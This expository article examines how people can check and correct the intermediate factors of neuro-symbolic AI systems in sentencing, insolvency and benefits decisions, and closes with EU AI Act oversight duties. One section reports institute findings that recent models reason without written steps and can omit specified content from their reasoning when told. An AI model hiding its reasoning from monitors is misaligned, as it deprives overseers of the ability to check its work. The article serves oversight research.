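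Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compare two ways of extracting factors from photographs of leaves. A decision tree then names the plant from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. An encoder trained on the final answers was 31 percentage points more accurate than a general-purpose model that had only received instructions. But on leaves that only the trained system named correctly, people disagreed with its description of the edge 59% of the time and of the shape 60% of the time. The less accurate system may therefore be easier to correct, because its factors are closer to what a person sees.

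### A sentencing pipeline with human validation

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) describes a design for minor traffic offences, for which Korean prosecutors can request a fine without a formal trial. The input consists of police observations of the driver, breathalyser results, interrogation records and accident reports. A language model extracts the factors mentioned in the official sentencing guidelines and writes them into a structured record.

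Each factor in the record comes with the passage that supports it and a flag for human validation. In Lee's example, the factor is "High risk to public traffic safety", and the passage, from page 2 of an incident report, describes a crash into the median barrier. The prosecutor sees the record next to the original documents, with the passages highlighted. Every flag starts as "false", and she has to switch it to "true" to validate the factor. Only validated factors reach the solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.

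For drunk driving, the blood alcohol level determines the type of offence. The solver then counts the special aggravating and mitigating factors, and the larger count determines whether the fine comes from a higher or a lower range. If the counts are equal, factors about the act outweigh factors about the offender. If aggravating factors outnumber mitigating ones by two or more, the solver recommends imprisonment, and the case no longer qualifies for the simplified procedure. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.12 and no earlier convictions would get the following results.

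| Validated factors | Result |
|---|---|
| One aggravating, one mitigating, both about the act | Fine of 5 to 8 million won |
| Two aggravating, one mitigating | Fine from the higher range |
| Two aggravating, none mitigating | Imprisonment |

A single missing mitigating factor can thus turn a fine into a recommendation for prison, whether the model failed to extract the factor or the prosecutor failed to validate it. The flag has only two values, so a factor she examined and rejected looks the same as one she never reached. Lee writes that every extracted value starts out unvalidated, but in the printed example the blood alcohol level has neither a flag nor a passage, although it determines the type of offence.

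The solver also checks for contradictions. If the prosecutor has validated two factors that exclude each other, it stops and sends her back to the record with both highlighted. This catches some errors, but an invented factor that fits the rest of the record would pass the check. Lee describes the resulting fine as guaranteed to be free of hallucination, meaning content that a language model has made up. That is true only of the calculation, because the solver will compute an exact fine from a made-up factor if the prosecutor validates it.

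Lee's paper presents a design but doesn't evaluate it. The planned studies would measure how accurately the model extracts facts and how much time prosecutors save, and would test whether the solver is sound. The plan doesn't include the hit rate, so the studies might not show how many wrong factors prosecutors catch.

### Wrong facts and wrong rules

Validation lets a person correct the extracted factors, but it doesn't fix errors in the rules applied to them. For example, Lee's rules raise the maximum fine by half when aggravating factors outnumber mitigating ones by two or more. But the same condition triggers imprisonment, which the solver checks first, so the increase can never apply to any of the three offences that Lee encodes. The unused line may be harmless, or it may be a mistake in translating the guidelines, and a prosecutor could not discover this by checking factors, even in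 every case.

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a system that makes factor errors easier to separate from rule errors. The system applies a Dutch law that lets the administrator of a bankrupt company undo transactions that harmed creditors, such as a director selling himself the company car shortly before the bankruptcy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand with the help of an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models supply only the facts and judgements the rules need, such as whether the debtor acted voluntarily.

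They tested three language models on ten cases, mostly difficult ones from a law journal, and compared both the verdicts and the factors with their own reading of the judgments. Each model reached the right verdict in six or seven cases. The table shows how the factors compare, and the range covers all three models and several settings.

| Factor | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" values found |
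|---|---|---|
| Debtor acted voluntarily | 78–88% | 88–100% |
| Creditors were harmed | 60–75% | 100% |
| Eight factors about who knew of the harm | 7–16% | 20–60% |

An administrator with limited time would do best to check the factors about knowledge. She could not have learned this from the verdicts alone. With only ten cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the groups is large.

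In one case all three models concluded that the debtor's knowledge was unproven, which made the verdict wrong. One model also tried to apply a legal presumption for transactions in the year before a bankruptcy, although the transaction dated from 2005 and the bankruptcy from 2009. The rules compared the dates and rejected the presumption, so this second error didn't affect the verdict, but the model's written explanation still included the false claim. The study didn't measure whether people would have caught either error. Boven and colleagues propose testing the system with insolvency practitioners who can change its inputs.

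Errors are harder to trace when a language model also writes the rules. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to translate the regulations of CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme, into formal rules. Their system checks whether an agency's stated reason for a decision can justify it under those rules. They tested it on 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. In one reversed case, for example, excessive income became the reason for approving benefits. The system classified about 98% correctly.

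But reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, so the test doesn't show what happens if the system extracts the wrong income. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that extraction errors can carry through to the result. No human checked the extracted facts.

Correcting facts may not address a person's complaint. In one case, a San Diego man lost his benefits because his monthly wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 together exceeded the limit. He accepted both figures but said someone had told him unemployment benefits would not count as income. His objection was to the rule, and he could not have raised it by editing the factors.

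In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a commercial system, made by their own company, in which a language model drafts eligibility rules from legislation and a solver applies them. The system's decisions matched the formal rules in all 225 test scenarios. Simpson and colleagues point out that this agreement follows from how a solver works and doesn't show that the rules match the law. The design moves the uncertainty from individual decisions to the writing of the rules, where experts can test them once for all later cases.

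Alternatively, a language model can apply the rules itself, but its accuracy can change without notice. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about a fictional set of rules for certifying spacecraft. By April, it no longer made most of its earlier errors, although its name and version had not changed. In a pilot on UK immigration cases, the company's system prepares evaluations and solicitors make the decisions.

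### What a source link can and cannot show

A link to the source passage makes some errors much easier to catch. If the model reports a crash but the linked passage describes a driver who stopped safely, the prosecutor can see the mismatch in a few seconds. Without the link, she would have to read the whole file to be sure that it described no crash.

The link is less helpful when the passage is accurate but the conclusion is debatable. A passage about a crash into a barrier confirms the crash, but the prosecutor still has to judge whether it amounts to "high risk to public traffic safety". In one of the Dutch cases, two language models cited the same earlier judgment and drew opposite conclusions about whether creditors had been harmed. A person who opened the link from either model would have found a real and relevant judgment. Apparent support can also persuade people to accept a wrong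 answer, as the experiment with physicians and cited sources showed.

A link to a correct passage can also leave a reviewer unaware of another passage that matters. The hearing record for the San Diego case contains two income limits for a single person, an ordinary limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for a wider category of households. The case file that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe contains only the higher one. This made no difference because the man's income exceeded both, but the choice of limit could decide the case for someone earning $1,700. A link to the passage with the $2,082 limit would let a reviewer confirm that number but wouldn't show that there was a lower limit.

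Comparing extracted factors with their source passages doesn't reveal facts the model omitted, because the record has no entry for them. Suppose a model extracts nine factors from a file, gets one wrong and misses two others. A prosecutor who compares all nine with their passages can find only one of the three errors. If she finds it, her hit rate would be 100% if researchers calculated it from the displayed factors alone.

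Reviewers would have to read the whole file to find factors that the model missed. Lee's interface is supposed to save them from scanning pages of text, and its highlighting draws their attention to passages the model has already used. The design also has no step for adding a missed factor.

Image-based systems with a fixed list of factors partly avoid this problem. The bird models report all 112 factors for every photograph, so a missed striped chest appears as a wrong "no". A system for legal cases could do the same by making the model answer "yes" or "no" for every factor in the guidelines. The prosecutor would still have no passage to check when the model wrongly answered "no", but would at least see the factor and the answer. Designers could also have a second language model search the file for missed factors, much like the second encoder suggested earlier for flagging doubtful ones.

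Neither remedy works for facts that aren't in the file. For example, Lee's rules for traffic injuries treat compensation of the victim as a mitigating factor. If a driver pays the victim after the police write their report, a prosecutor who reads only the documents won't know about the payment. The person affected by the decision may be the best one to catch such omissions, even without legal training.

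### People checking queries and specifications

Someone also has to check the rules, and studies of database queries are partly comparable. A language model translates a user's question from ordinary language into the query language SQL, and the database runs the query. The facts are already in the database, so the user has to judge whether the query retrieves the right information.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets users correct a database query without knowing SQL. The system explains the query as a series of steps in plain language, and users edit the explanation when they see a wrong step. In experiments that included a study with 24 people, this worked better than several leading alternatives. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) identified 48 types of error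 in generated queries. In its study with 26 people, existing ways of handling these errors were of limited use on complex queries. Length is one obstacle, since students in an earlier comparison of query explanations easily got lost in long and complicated queries, according to *SQLucid* (2024).

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) measured how well people detect faults in formal rules. Its 62 participants saw starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They earned extra money for right answers.

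On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win, but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. A few wrong answers may have come from people who rejected a faulty specification for the wrong reason. Still, Siu and colleagues found a general tendency to approve specifications, and suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. If people validate rules this way, they will tend to miss the cases in which the rules fail.

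In Siu and colleagues' study, accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, although participants preferred the text. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better overall, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Lee proposes to show prosecutors the solver's calculation as a tree. That tree traces a single case, which is probably easier to check than a rule for all cases, but the study's finding about format is a reason to test it first.

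Other studies suggest that checking a single case is easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students and researchers trained in a similar logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the game, though their training and the choice between only two answers may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests giving the two jobs to different people. A prosecutor would validate the facts of each case, and specialists would test the rules on many examples before anyone uses them.

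Few researchers have studied whether people can understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that described such specifications as understandable to people, and found that no one other than the researchers had tried to interpret the specifications in any of them.

### Captions as an editable layer

The intermediate layer can also be ordinary prose. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a model that processes both images and text writes several captions for each photograph. A program removes the category names from the captions, and a second model learns to classify the photograph from the captions alone, so all its information about the photograph is in text that a person can read and change. The classifier named the right species for 76.9% of bird photographs.

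Free text lets a person add factors that a fixed list leaves out. A radiologist using the knee system had nowhere to enter a cyst, but a system that uses captions would let her write it in. Editing captions takes more care, because the classifier averages its results over up to five of them, and a person who corrects "red wing" in one leaves the mistake in the others.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested the effect of edits on photographs from the 20 categories that the system most often got wrong. They added one phrase typical of the correct category to each caption.

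| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

No people took part in what the paper calls human intervention. A program looked up the right answer and used it to choose each phrase from those that had strongly influenced the classifier on training images. Nobody checked whether the phrase was true of the photograph. The gains therefore show that the classifier responds to edits, but not that a person who describes the photograph correctly would improve the result.

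Cagliyan and colleagues describe their design as free of leakage because the model that writes the captions is not trained on the classification task. The classifier could still learn from patterns in the captions' wording, for instance if the captions for one species tend to be longer. Designers could test for this by rewording the captions without changing their meaning. If the decisions change, a person's truthful correction could also have unintended effects because of how she words it.

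### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person can correct this text, but the correction may not change the answer, because the model still has access to the original question and can carry out steps that it never writes down. Similarly, editing a factor has no effect on the output of a network that predicts factors only as a side task.

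Models can now do a great deal without writing out steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. These problems would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

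The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical paper behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. These findings show that an overseer can't assume the written steps contain everything the answer depends on, though they don't show that models usually ignore what they write.

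The Dutch insolvency system has a similar gap on a smaller scale. Its language models return a written explanation with each "yes" or "no" answer, but the rules use only the answer. An administrator who corrected a false statement in the explanation would not change the verdict unless she also changed the answer.

Designers can make edits affect the result by passing only the corrected text, without the original documents, to a separate model or a solver. The caption system handles photographs this way. A second language model might still reason in ways that nobody can read, but a person who has checked the text would have checked all the information the model received about the case.

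### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
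- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping judicial authorities apply the law to facts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

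Factor correction could help a provider meet this demand, but it would not be enough by itself. Readable factors make an output easier to interpret, and a person who can change them can intervene in a particular case. But under Article 14, she should also be able to reject the result even if every factor is right. In Lee's design, the language model is instructed to copy the solver's fine into the indictment word for word. A prosecutor who considers the fine unjust, or suspects an error in the rules, can change it only by altering the facts. A similar system in the EU would need a separate way to overrule the result, so that nobody has to record false facts to reach a fair decision.

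The article requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must find. A screen with editable factors is weak evidence of effective oversight if a third of its users never edit anything, as in the experiments with emails and birds. A provider could give stronger evidence by planting known errors, including omitted facts, in realistic files and measuring how many the intended overseers find.
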